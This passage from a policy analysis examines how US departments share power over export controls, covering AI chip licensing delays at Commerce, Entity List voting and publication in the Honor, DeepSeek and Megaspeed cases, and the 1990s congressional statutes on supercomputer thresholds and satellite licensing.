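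About eight months passed between Trump's announcement and the August deliveries. The State Department's review helps to explain the first few months, but Chinese import controls better explain the later ones, because many buyers had American approval by then. The eight-month gap therefore overstates the delay caused by American departments.

Other departments also seem to have lost power over these licences as the year went on. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff in recent months to approve H200 sales quickly. Two unnamed people said that he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. The order allows such approvals, since the Operating Committee's chair can overrule an objection and the department may then decide not to appeal. But if Kessler's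 staff issued the licences without going to the committee, the departments lost their right under the order to appeal.

### Delays inside Commerce

Exporters also wait a long time for licences that no other department opposes. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a 2026 Bloomberg article republished by TTNews, cites more than 20 people familiar with BIS. It reports that nearly a fifth of the employees in BIS's licensing arm, Export Administration, had left since March 2024, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licences. BIS as a whole had lost 101 people, or 19 percent of its staff.

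Senior officials also took more control of individual licences. BIS handles more than a hundred a day, and earlier heads of the agency rarely looked at them one by one. Several of the people said Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly all of them and had software that let him do so. They also said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded to make the final decision and had delayed chip licences. When companies complained, Kessler told them to call him. Another person familiar with BIS's work denied the account of Lutnick's role and said that closer control had not caused a backlog.

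Early in 2025 BIS also told licensing officers to stop processing applications. The pause lasted for months, according to one person and a photographed document, although Kessler later told staff there had been no pause. BIS stopped work on applications whether or not anyone objected to them, so disagreement between departments did not cause this delay.

The number of licences that BIS processed fell by about 25 percent in 2025. The person who defended BIS blamed a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications. Together these could explain the entire drop. If BIS received 85 percent of the usual applications and worked for 88 percent of the year, it would process about 75 percent of the usual number (0.85 × 0.88). This assumes that BIS processed no licences during the shutdown and never caught up, and that the shutdown didn't cause any of the fall in applications.

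The shutdown began in October 2025, so it can't explain the longer waits in the first half of that year, when chip companies reported an average of 76 days for exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. A fall in applications should have shortened the wait. Bloomberg compared the 76 days with BIS's average of 38 days in fiscal year 2023, but that average covers goods of every kind. According to the person who defended BIS, chip exports to allies usually need a licence only if the product could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. The chip companies' applications may therefore have been unusually difficult cases that would have taken longer in any year.

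Even so, formal disputes probably caused little of the increase. If departments dispute 1 percent of applications, and each dispute takes the full 51 days before it reaches the President, disputes add about half a day to the average wait. For disputes alone to add 38 days to the average, each would have to last more than ten years. Even if departments disputed 10 percent of chip licence applications, each dispute would have to add more than a year.

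The other departments may share some of the blame for the 76-day average, because slow reviews and requests for information could also lengthen it without any formal dispute. The dates on each application would help to show how much they contributed. Commerce is responsible for any wait before BIS refers an application or after the departments agree on it, and time in the appeal committees comes from disagreement. The average combines all these delays, and BIS had not published its annual reports for 2024 or 2025 when Bloomberg's article appeared.

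## How Commerce can keep a firm off the Entity List

If some departments want a firm on the Entity List, they need the End-User Review Committee to vote for the listing and BIS to publish it. Delay at either step helps the firm by keeping it off the list, unlike delay in licensing, which holds up the licence.

### Who votes, and how

The committee's rules are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. Commerce chairs the committee, State, Defense and Energy are also members, and Treasury joins "where appropriate". Any member department can propose a firm, and the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair first circulates the proposal, unless every member agrees to wait.

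Adding a firm to the Entity List takes a majority vote. When four departments vote, Commerce needs one ally to block a listing, because two votes out of four are not a majority. When Treasury also votes, three votes out of five are enough to add a firm, so Commerce needs two allies. The regulation doesn't specify when Treasury's participation is appropriate, although whether Treasury votes can decide the result.

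A department that dislikes the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the President, as in a licence dispute. If the Committee or the Board fails to reach a majority by its deadline, the case moves up anyway, whereas in licensing a tie leaves the chair's decision in place. The time limits for appeals are the same as in licensing, so a disputed proposal should reach the President at most 67 days after the chair circulates it (30 for the first vote, 16 for each of the two higher bodies and 5 for the last appeal).

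Removing a firm from the list, or changing its entry, takes a unanimous vote. Departments that want the firm removed can appeal to the Advisory Committee, where a majority is enough, so the unanimity rule protects a listing less than it seems to. The End-User Review Committee also approves trusted foreign buyers, who can receive certain goods without individual licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to approve such a buyer but only a majority to remove one. In both procedures, tightening controls takes fewer votes than loosening them.

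### From the vote to the Federal Register

After the committee votes to add a firm, the chair passes the decision to BIS, which drafts the change and issues it as a rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The firm is not on the list until BIS issues the rule, and exporters can treat it as they did before. The other departments don't review the draft, because their vote already counts as consent to publish. The committee can also decide to inform a company privately by letter, but a BIS official has to sign the letter.

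BIS has no deadline for publishing a listing after the vote. The appeal rules are little help to a department that won the vote, because they are for departments that disagree with the result. Commerce also has some control before the vote, because it chairs the committee. The chair must circulate proposals, but the regulation sets no time limit for doing so, and the 30 days for voting start only when a proposal is circulated.

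Commerce therefore has one vote out of four or five, but it also controls two steps that can take any length of time. A Secretary of Commerce who opposes a listing has good reason to delay it at those steps, because delay requires no votes, while reversing a listing may require several.

It is much harder to show that a Secretary has done this. A firm may be missing from the list because nobody proposed adding it, because the vote was tied, because BIS was short of staff, or because the President wanted to wait. The list doesn't give the reason, so the cases below are useful mainly where something is known about the vote.

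### A tied vote on Honor

Huawei sold its Honor phone business in November 2020, after its place on the Entity List had made it hard to buy advanced chips. The worry was that Honor could now buy what Huawei couldn't. According to press reports in September 2021, the committee split evenly on whether to list Honor, with Defense and Energy in favor and Commerce and State against.

If those reports are right, Commerce had nothing to publish. Under the rules, the case should have gone to the Advisory Committee and then to the Board. The same four departments vote in both, so if their senior officials had supported their staff, they would have tied twice more and left the decision to the President. It isn't clear how far the case went, but no listing followed.

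Commerce kept Honor off the list by casting an ordinary vote, with State's support, under a default that leaves a firm unlisted when the vote is tied. If State had changed its mind, the committee would have approved the listing by three votes to one. If Treasury had also voted, a tie would have been impossible. The Honor case is therefore good evidence that a tied committee favors the firm, but it doesn't show what Commerce does after it loses a vote.

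### More than 100 approved firms

In 2025 the committee approved listings for the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT, and more than 100 other companies. Commerce had not listed them as of June 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. A senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. Reuters' sources said the administration was holding off because it did not want to raise tensions with Beijing.

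The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) paused additions of every kind after publishing a round on October 9, 2025 (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, calculated that BIS had added firms every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, it would have issued about seven more rounds by June 26, 2026, when they made their count, but it had issued none.

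Staff losses at BIS don't fully explain this. BIS took a Chinese company off the list in November 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revisions to the Entity List*, 2025), so it could still publish changes when it wanted to. Removing one company takes much less work than listing 100, but eight months is a long time even for the larger job.

The trade truce with China is a better explanation. In September 2025, a BIS rule extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which added an estimated 20,000 companies in China, according to Koren and Spicher. China retaliated. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, that October, Commerce suspended the rule for a year and paused other export control actions affecting China.

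Defenders of the pause can therefore point to a recent change to the Entity List that set off a trade conflict. The comparison is imperfect because that rule affected roughly 200 times as many companies as the unpublished listings would. But DeepSeek is one of China's best-known AI companies, and Beijing might care more about it than about hundreds of obscure traders.

The pause also means the list gradually stops covering the businesses it was meant to restrict, because firms that buy goods for others can change their names faster than officials can find them. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology Company, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. BIS had to amend the entry in 2022 and again in 2024 because the company kept renaming itself.

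Accounts differ on who decided to wait. Stan attributes the decision to the Trump administration as a whole, whereas Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, attributes it to Lutnick. The timing favors Stan's version, because the pause began around a summit between the two presidents, so Commerce may have been carrying out Trump's China policy. The case shows that a majority on the committee can't get a firm listed, but it is weak evidence that Commerce can defy the rest of the government.

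### The dispute over Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a data center company based in Singapore. It and a Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips to China over two years, according to a report by The Information that Rogelberg cites. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reported that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law.

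Commerce started investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The Department of Justice (2026) described what followed in a joint statement with Commerce on November 17. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

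By 2026 several cabinet members wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview on November 13 that Treasury, Defense, State and the Trade Representative had favored the listing "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

Caputo and Curi, relying on unnamed sources, reported that President Trump approved action in May, in August and at the White House meeting on November 5, and that Lutnick stalled each time. Business Standard's *Lutnick stalled Trump's crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026) describes the third approval as covering companies suspected of diverting chips. Trump may therefore have approved a general crackdown without telling Lutnick to list Megaspeed by name, which would have left Lutnick more room to argue about how and when to act.

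Bessent's remark about the pen is accurate about publishing a listing, which only BIS can do, but misleading about the decision to list, on which Commerce has one vote. The Trade Representative has no seat on the committee, but if Treasury took part, Treasury, Defense and State would have had three of the five votes, a majority without Energy. Any of the three could have proposed listing Megaspeed and expected a vote within about a month.

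Perhaps the other departments forced a vote and won, but BIS didn't publish the listing. Perhaps Commerce, which chairs the committee, never circulated a proposal. The other departments may also have preferred to persuade Lutnick or go to the President instead of using the committee. In the first two cases, Commerce used its control of the procedure to defeat the other departments, while in the third they didn't use a power they already had. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that it would be unusual for Commerce to disregard other agencies' advice on such a matter. His comment suggests that the departments normally settle listings by agreement and may have had little practice in forcing a vote.

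### Commerce's defense

Commerce denied the confrontation that Curi and Caputo had reported, and defended its record in the joint statement with Justice. The two departments credited Commerce with finding the suspicious activity and starting the investigation, and said that prosecutors under Trump had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. They didn't mention the Entity List or explain why Megaspeed was not on it.

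Officials sometimes have a good reason to delay listing a firm during a criminal investigation, because the listing can alert suspects, who might then destroy evidence. That reason is not very convincing here, because Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least June 2025, when federal agents visited its offices.

Lutnick's reported reason was fear of a trade war with China. According to a New York Times report that Rogelberg cites, Lutnick also questioned the rush to cancel a $7 billion deal under which Oracle, an American cloud company, would lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent. The trade argument is much stronger for Tencent or DeepSeek than for Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore. Beijing might still have objected to listing Megaspeed if it saw this as the start of a wider campaign, and Lutnick's opponents did want action against several companies.

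The delay may also have done less damage than its length suggests, because Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list 17 months before BIS acted. But that list binds only Nvidia, while an Entity List entry also binds server makers, resellers and anyone else who handles goods covered by the US export rules.

### The listing of November 23

On November 12 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after his personal connection to Megaspeed's former chief executive became public. Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, and hours later BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed to the Entity List.

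The rule covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Officials will review licence applications for sales to them under a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but it did not find that they had diverted any. According to the rule, the End-User Review Committee decided on the additions, but it isn't clear when it voted.

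The listing came about six months after Trump's first reported approval, 18 days after his third, and 12 days after Axios reported the cabinet dispute. The third approval might have been enough on its own, but the first two had apparently not led to a listing, and the main new factor in November was public attention. Bessent had blamed Commerce on television, and senators from both parties were demanding that Lutnick explain himself. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, later asked why Commerce had acted only after the scandal broke.

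### The Senate inquiry in December

Lutnick first agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on December 10. After he withdrew, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, told Commerce to keep all its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed and summoned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Lutnick then offered to answer questions in private, as Zimmermann (2026) reported on December 2 in *Lutnick agrees to closed-door Senate banking committee interview*. He had not yet testified when Mollman (2026) reviewed the inquiry on December 8 in *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*.

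A Senate committee voted to subpoena Commerce Secretary Lutnick if he did not appear on December 17, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Senate Panel Moves To Subpoena Commerce Secretary Lutnick* (2026). On December 3, the Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would testify publicly and voluntarily on the 17th.

Senators from both parties questioned Huang in early December, but the inquiry has so far revealed little about why Commerce waited. More specific evidence comes from the House, where two Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, wrote to Lutnick about a New York Times report. According to the report, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the BIS investigators in August 2025 and indicated that Kessler had authorized him to do so. A Commerce official told Newsweek that Kessler had not explicitly authorized the contact beforehand, and that once he learned of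 it he told the investigators to proceed "strictly by the book".

Teter testified behind closed doors on December 2, and the committees released the transcript five days later. He said he had contacted BIS after learning that Singaporean authorities had questioned Megaspeed's chief executive, to find out what was happening and whether Nvidia could provide information. He did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged a listing. His account doesn't rule out that Nvidia influenced Commerce in other ways, such as through Huang's contacts with Lutnick, but no testimony had established that it did.

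The political consequences for Lutnick are also not yet clear. Cotton said something had gone "badly wrong" inside Commerce, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, was prepared to withhold money from the department. A White House official told Newsweek that Trump still had complete confidence in Lutnick.

The committee's records would be the most useful evidence. If they show that a majority voted to add Megaspeed to the Entity List in the spring of 2026, Commerce held back a decision that the government had formally made. If the first vote took place in November, the other departments will have to explain why none of them forced a vote earlier.

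### Formal votes and actual power

| Firm | Committee vote | Who reportedly opposed or delayed the listing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honor, 2021 | Two to two | Commerce and State | No listing |
| DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 others, 2025 | In favor | The administration or Lutnick, depending on the account | Unpublished in June 2026 |
| Megaspeed, 2026 | In favor, date unclear | Lutnick | Listed on November 23 |

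The committee's voting rule alone is enough to predict the outcome of Honor's case, but not what happened to the Chinese firms approved for listing. In terms of veto-player theory, Commerce is not a veto player in the committee, but its control of publication can make it one after the vote. That veto lasts only as long as the President agrees with the delay, doesn't know about it, or doesn't do enough to end it.

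The Megaspeed case is the best evidence for the last of these possibilities. If Caputo and Curi's sources are right, the President approved action twice and nothing happened, even though he could have dismissed Lutnick at any time. This fits Krasner's view that bureaucratic interests matter more when officials carry out a decision than when a president makes it. But the evidence is mostly anonymous accounts, some of which probably came from Lutnick's rivals. Bessent's on-the-record statement supports the claim that the departments disagreed, but not that Lutnick ignored the President.

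Commerce's control of publication mostly produces deadlock, but it can also make later changes more abrupt. The regulation sets no expiry date for approved listings, and they need no further review, so they can build up while BIS publishes nothing. If DeepSeek, CXMT and the others are still waiting, BIS could list more than 100 Chinese companies in a single day, even if no department had changed its position since 2025.

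## What happened when Congress fixed the rules for supercomputers and satellites

The AI chip thresholds and the voting rules for the Entity List are in regulations, which a president can change without Congress. In the late 1990s Congress wrote two export control rules into statute, after American companies sold computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and helped investigate rocket failures in China. The supercomputer statute let the president keep adjusting the performance threshold, and presidents raised it five times by early 2002. The satellite statute gave licensing to the State Department and did not let the president take it back, and that rule lasted almost 14 years.

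### Supercomputer thresholds and country tiers

The old controls measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. GAO reported in 2000 that the score depended almost entirely on the processor's clock speed. The score left out how quickly the machine fetched data from memory and how it was connected to other machines. Total processing performance, the measure for AI chips, also leaves out both factors.

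In 1992 Commerce required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The department raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994. In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers.

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia and others | Never |
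| 2 | Most of Latin America, and parts of Asia, Africa and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Always, with almost no chance of approval |

Commerce and Defense had jointly commissioned the Stanford University study behind these changes. GAO found in 1998 that the study lacked evidence for its conclusion that governments could no longer control such computers. According to GAO testimony, the government had also relaxed the rules without identifying how countries such as India and Pakistan could use the machines for military purposes. Agreement between the two departments, which often disagreed, therefore did not guarantee good evidence.

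### Sales to Russian nuclear laboratories

The 1996 rules left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military. In the fall of 1995, two American manufacturers had applied for licences to sell computers to Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratories. Press reports identified the manufacturers as Convex and IBM and said the laboratories wanted to model pollution. According to GAO, Commerce returned the applications without action, which blocked the sales.

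In the fall of 1996, Silicon Graphics sold four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear site, for $650,000 without a licence, and a European distributor sold an IBM machine to Russia's atomic energy ministry for $7 million. Ministry officials said they would use the computers to maintain nuclear weapons. Silicon Graphics said it had not known that Chelyabinsk was a nuclear site. But a 1995 Commerce guide for exporters had listed the site's product line as "development of nuclear weapons", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*.

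GAO calculated that Chelyabinsk could link its new machines into a cluster of about 9,000 MTOPS, more powerful than any single computer a Russian buyer could import without a licence. The United States demanded the return of the IBM computers at Arzamas-16. After two years of talks, it agreed that Russia would instead move them to a commercial computing center in the same town.

### Ten days to object

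Congress responded with the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which became law on November 18, 1997. The amended text appears in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*. A company that wanted to send a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country had to notify Commerce, which had 24 hours to inform Defense, Energy, State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of these five agencies objected in writing within ten days, the company had to apply for a licence; otherwise it could ship the computer.

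Suppose an American company wanted to sell a 5,000-MTOPS computer to an Indian university in 1998. The 1996 rules required no licence, because the buyer was civilian and the computer was below 7,000 MTOPS. But under the act, Defense could object on the eighth day without persuading any other department. The company would then have to go through the ordinary licensing procedure, where Defense could be overruled, so a single department could delay the sale but not forbid it.

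The departments did not object often. Of 938 notices from February 1998 to March 1999, they let 828 exports proceed and required licence applications for 101, or about 11 percent, according to GAO.

The act also slowed changes to the threshold for giving notice. To raise it, the president had to send Congress a report on which foreign suppliers sold comparable computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect US security. He then had to wait six months. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000. The president could add a country to tier 3 without waiting, but removing one took 120 days, and the act did not allow him to remove China or Russia.

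Commerce also had to inspect every computer above the notice threshold after delivery to a tier 3 country. By January 2002 it had a backlog of about 700 inspections, including some for computers no longer powerful enough to need controls.

### How the thresholds kept rising

The table shows the licensing threshold for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. The notice threshold took effect later because of the waiting period.

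| Date announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Notice needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | No notice rule |
| 1994 | 1,500 | No notice rule |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | No notice rule |
| November 1997 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500, from August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000, due in February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Notices ended in March 2001 |
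| January 2002 | 190,000 | None |

Presidents raised the licensing threshold twice in the four years before Congress acted, and five times between July 1999 and January 2002. The statute therefore did not keep the threshold stable, but every change was an increase, and computers were improving very quickly. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so the civilian threshold of 1996 would have covered many office computers.

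The waiting period applied only to the notice threshold. President Clinton raised the licensing threshold to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 with immediate effect, and the notice threshold was due to reach the same level six months later. Once the two were equal, every computer that required notice already required a licence, so the notice rule had no effect. Exporters have not had to give notice since March 20, 2001, according to BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. Congress had not repealed the rule but had let the president change the notice threshold.

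The reports to Congress were also poor. GAO found that the July 1999 report failed to assess how military use of the computers would affect national security. The August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses below the new threshold. It justified the figure of 28,000 with a forecast that eight-processor computers with a score of 26,000 would be widely available within months. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the reports still did not fully meet the act's requirements. Under the act, Congress could reject a bad report only by passing another law before the waiting period ended.

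### Clusters overtake the measure

By 2000, engineers had linked readily available components into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new threshold. One research center in India, a tier 3 country, had built such a system. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective because they limited individual machines, and buyers could combine many smaller ones.

Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, its operators had to schedule work and move data by hand. Controls on complete supercomputers could therefore still slow a weapons program, although they could not stop it from getting the computing power.

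Many military projects also needed less power than the thresholds assumed. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an often-told story that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer. But simulating a nuclear explosion also requires secret data from real tests, which few countries have. A country's computing power was therefore only a rough guide to what its military could do.

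GAO recommended that Commerce convene a panel of experts to find a better approach. Energy agreed. Commerce and Defense accepted most of GAO's findings but said they were already studying the problem with other departments. When GAO asked for evidence of this work, neither provided any.

Correcting the measure took ten years. In 1995 the Stanford study had called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls. In January 2001 Clinton said he favored ending the supercomputer controls but had to keep them because of the 1998 act. The House rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 to 207. The measure changed after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted a new one in December 2005. The delay was due partly to the statute and partly to the need for international agreement.

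### Satellite licensing moves to Commerce

The departments fought over who should license satellites. Commercial communications satellites often carry military data, and the technology for attaching them to rockets can also improve ballistic missiles. State licensed most of these satellites as weapons, under a law that let it disregard commercial interests, whereas Commerce had to consider them.

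Which department controlled a satellite could decide whether its sale went ahead. When the United States imposed sanctions on China in 1993 over missile technology, it blocked satellites under State's control but allowed those under Commerce's, according to 1998 testimony from GAO. In ordinary times the departments differed mostly in the conditions they put on licences, since neither had ever refused one for a satellite launch.

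In 1990 President George H. W. Bush ordered State to give up control of dual-use items unless this would endanger significant security interests. In October 1992 State transferred some satellites to Commerce but kept those with any of nine sensitive features, such as resistance to jamming. Commerce and the manufacturers wanted those transferred too.

In October 1995 the Secretary of State refused to transfer control over exports of commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department. Commerce appealed to the National Security Council and the President, and in March 1996 Clinton overturned the decision and gave Commerce control over all of them. This is good evidence that conflict between departments can cause a reversal, but Commerce may have succeeded because Clinton already shared its view.

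To reassure Defense and State, the administration required the Operating Committee to decide licences for these satellites by majority vote, instead of leaving the decision to its chair. Defense still lost influence, because State had routinely deferred to its security objections, and Defense now had to persuade a majority of the departments or appeal to the cabinet-level board.

### Congress gives satellites back to State

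In February 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Insurers wanted an explanation before they would cover more launches, so the Chinese launch company invited experts from Loral, Hughes and other Western firms to review the failure. No US official took part, according to *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020). A congressional review later found that companies had passed technical information to China without the required State Department licences, according to The Space Review.

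These revelations helped persuade Congress to reverse Clinton's decision, according to Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*. The case against Commerce was weaker than it looked, because the rocket had crashed a month before Clinton announced the transfer and about eight months before it took legal effect. The transfer therefore could not have caused the crash or the need for a review. However, there had been confusion over whether Commerce could approve such an exchange of information.

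*Public Law 105-261*, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1999, moved all satellites and related items to the State Department's list of weapons from March 15, 1999. "Related items" included fuel, spare parts and the equipment used to service satellites on the ground. Defense had to monitor every aspect of a launch abroad at the exporter's expense, except in NATO countries and some other allied countries. The President could no longer move satellites back to Commerce, even if every department wanted him to.

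By 2012 the Departments of State and Defense, which had gained from the law, wanted Congress to change it. Their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that treating ordinary communications satellites as weapons did little for security. Foreign companies sold equivalent satellites, and no other country with a space industry controlled all commercial satellites so strictly.

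The list of activities that Defense had to monitor was also out of date. The law required American manufacturers in Russia to keep guarding a custom-made table that had held a satellite, even after workers had moved the satellite to the rocket. But it did not require anyone to monitor talks between American and Russian engineers about adapting a Russian engine for an American rocket. Defense could choose to monitor such talks, but had to pay for the monitoring itself.

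Some members of Congress still did not trust the president with the decision. In the *Turner Statement on Release of 1248 Report* (2012), Mike Turner, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for military space programs, criticized the request for "blanket authority" to relax controls. Congress repealed the 1999 provision in the defense authorization act for 2013, which President Obama signed on January 2, 2013, according to the Office of Space Commerce. The transfer took effect in November 2014, more than five years after the administration began its review of export controls. Congress insisted on keeping the ban on satellite exports to China, so the law changed only for other customers.

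### How much business the satellite law cost

Estimates of the damage vary widely. Trade associations supplied the figures in Issue Number One (2012) and Flight International. The Space Review gives its own averages, and Hoffner summarizes a 2007 study by the Air Force and the Commerce Department.

| Source | US market share before | US market share after |
|---|---|---|
| Issue Number One | 75 percent in 1995 | 25 percent in 2005 |
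| Flight International | 75 percent on average over ten years | 45 percent in 2000 |
| The Space Review | 83 percent on average before 1999 | 50 percent |
| Hoffner | 63 percent in 1996–98 | 41 percent in 2002–05 |

All four show a large fall, but market shares in this industry are calculated from very few sales. In 2000 American manufacturers won 13 orders and European ones 16. If two of the European orders had gone to American manufacturers, the American share would have been 52 percent instead of 45.

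Estimates of lost revenue differ even more. Members of the aerospace trade association said the rules cost them $20.8 billion a year. Companies in the 2007 study reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or about $0.6 billion a year. Both figures come from companies that wanted looser rules, and the larger one may cover more than satellites.

The cause of the decline was also disputed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*, the State Department attributed much of it to stronger competitors and technical faults in American satellites. Hoffner adds that the telecommunications industry crashed in the early 2000s and that Europe and China would have developed their own satellites anyway. The American share also recovered to 69 percent in 2013, while the State Department was still in charge.

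Hoffner's objection to the usual before-and-after comparison is partly right. The industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, often three or more years after the sale, so much of the revenue from 1996 to 1998 came from satellites sold while State controlled most of them. But this delay can't explain the drop in 2000, the year after the law took effect, because the figures for that year count new orders. American companies probably lost some sales because of the law, especially in China, where operators stopped buying satellites subject to US export rules. The evidence is too weak to say how much of the overall decline the law caused.

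### What each statute kept stable

The two statutes had different effects because Congress fixed different things.

| | Supercomputers | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| What the statute fixed | The procedure for notices and for raising the notice threshold | Which department issued licences, and under which law |
| What the president could still change | The thresholds, after a report and a wait for notices | Very little |
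| Stability | Five increases from 1999 to 2002 | No change of department from 1999 to 2014 |
| Main error | Thresholds based on poor evidence and an outdated measure | Weapons rules for ordinary commercial products |
| Time needed to correct it | Ten years from the first warning about the measure | Five years from the start of the review |

The satellite statute ended the swings between State and Commerce. Before 1999, the executive branch had moved jurisdiction over satellites twice in four years. Afterwards, two changes of president did not alter it. But Congress created this stability by reversing the policy itself, in response to a scandal, and its rule stayed in force after the departments that enforced it stopped supporting it. Because the rule was in statute, State, Defense and Commerce could no longer correct it by agreement alone.

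### Thresholds for AI chips

Thresholds for AI chips may still be useful even though the supercomputer limits failed. Buyers could get around the MTOPS limits by building clusters from parts that were available almost anywhere. Only a few firms can make the best AI chips, so controls on them leave buyers with fewer substitutes. But developers also combine AI chips in large numbers, and BIS has had to add a test for smaller chips. If Chinese factories produce enough good chips, the American limits will face the same problem as the MTOPS limits did.

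The danger of putting a technical measure in statute does apply to AI chips. BIS took only a year to drop the link condition that Nvidia had avoided with the H800. If Congress had written that condition into law in October 2022, companies could have kept selling the chip to China without a licence until Congress amended the law. A law that controlled only shipments would also not have covered renting chips in overseas data centers, much as the satellite law did not cover the talks about rocket engines.

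Congress could instead copy the 1998 act and let the president set the thresholds, but require him to report and wait before loosening them. Such a law would have covered the H200 decision only if it applied to the standards for judging licence applications as well as to thresholds. A 60-day wait from Trump's announcement on December 8, 2025 would have ended in early February, about three weeks after BIS changed the rule. A six-month wait would have lasted until June and given opponents much more time, but they would still have needed a new law to stop the change. Neither wait would have delayed the H20 reversal, because the government made that change by promising to grant individual licences.

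## How the White House settles disputes between departments

Departments settle disagreements about a single chip sale through committees, with votes and deadlines, but disagreements about what the chip rules should say have no such timetable. Departments can take those to the National Security Council (NSC), and the president's budget office separately reviews most major draft rules. A Secretary or a company with access to the president can sometimes bypass both.

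### From working group to president

Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in 1947 to advise the president on security policy. By law its members include the Secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury. The law does not make the Secretary of Commerce a member, although the president can invite him. The national security adviser runs the Council's staff, who do most of the daily work.

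Since 1989, presidents have used three layers of committees below the full National Security Council. At the lowest level, officials of about assistant secretary rank draw up options. The Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, narrows the options. The Secretaries meet as the Principals Committee and send the president whatever they can't settle.

These committees work by consensus, and the national security adviser can't give departments orders. But the adviser can show every department the same evidence, make each one state its objections, and warn a Secretary who holds out that the president will hear the case with everyone present. A department that expects to lose in front of the president has a reason to settle before then.

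Departments have little reason to compromise if the president decides case by case after hearing whoever has access to him, because each can hope to be the last to see him. Suppose Commerce wants to let a chip be sold to China and Defense doesn't. With a working coordinator, they might agree to permit sales to civilian buyers who accept inspections, and the president would approve the agreed text. Without one, the president might approve the sale after the Secretary of Commerce brings the chipmaker's chief executive to see him, then forbid it a month later when the Secretary of Defense brings an intelligence report.

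### Review of draft rules

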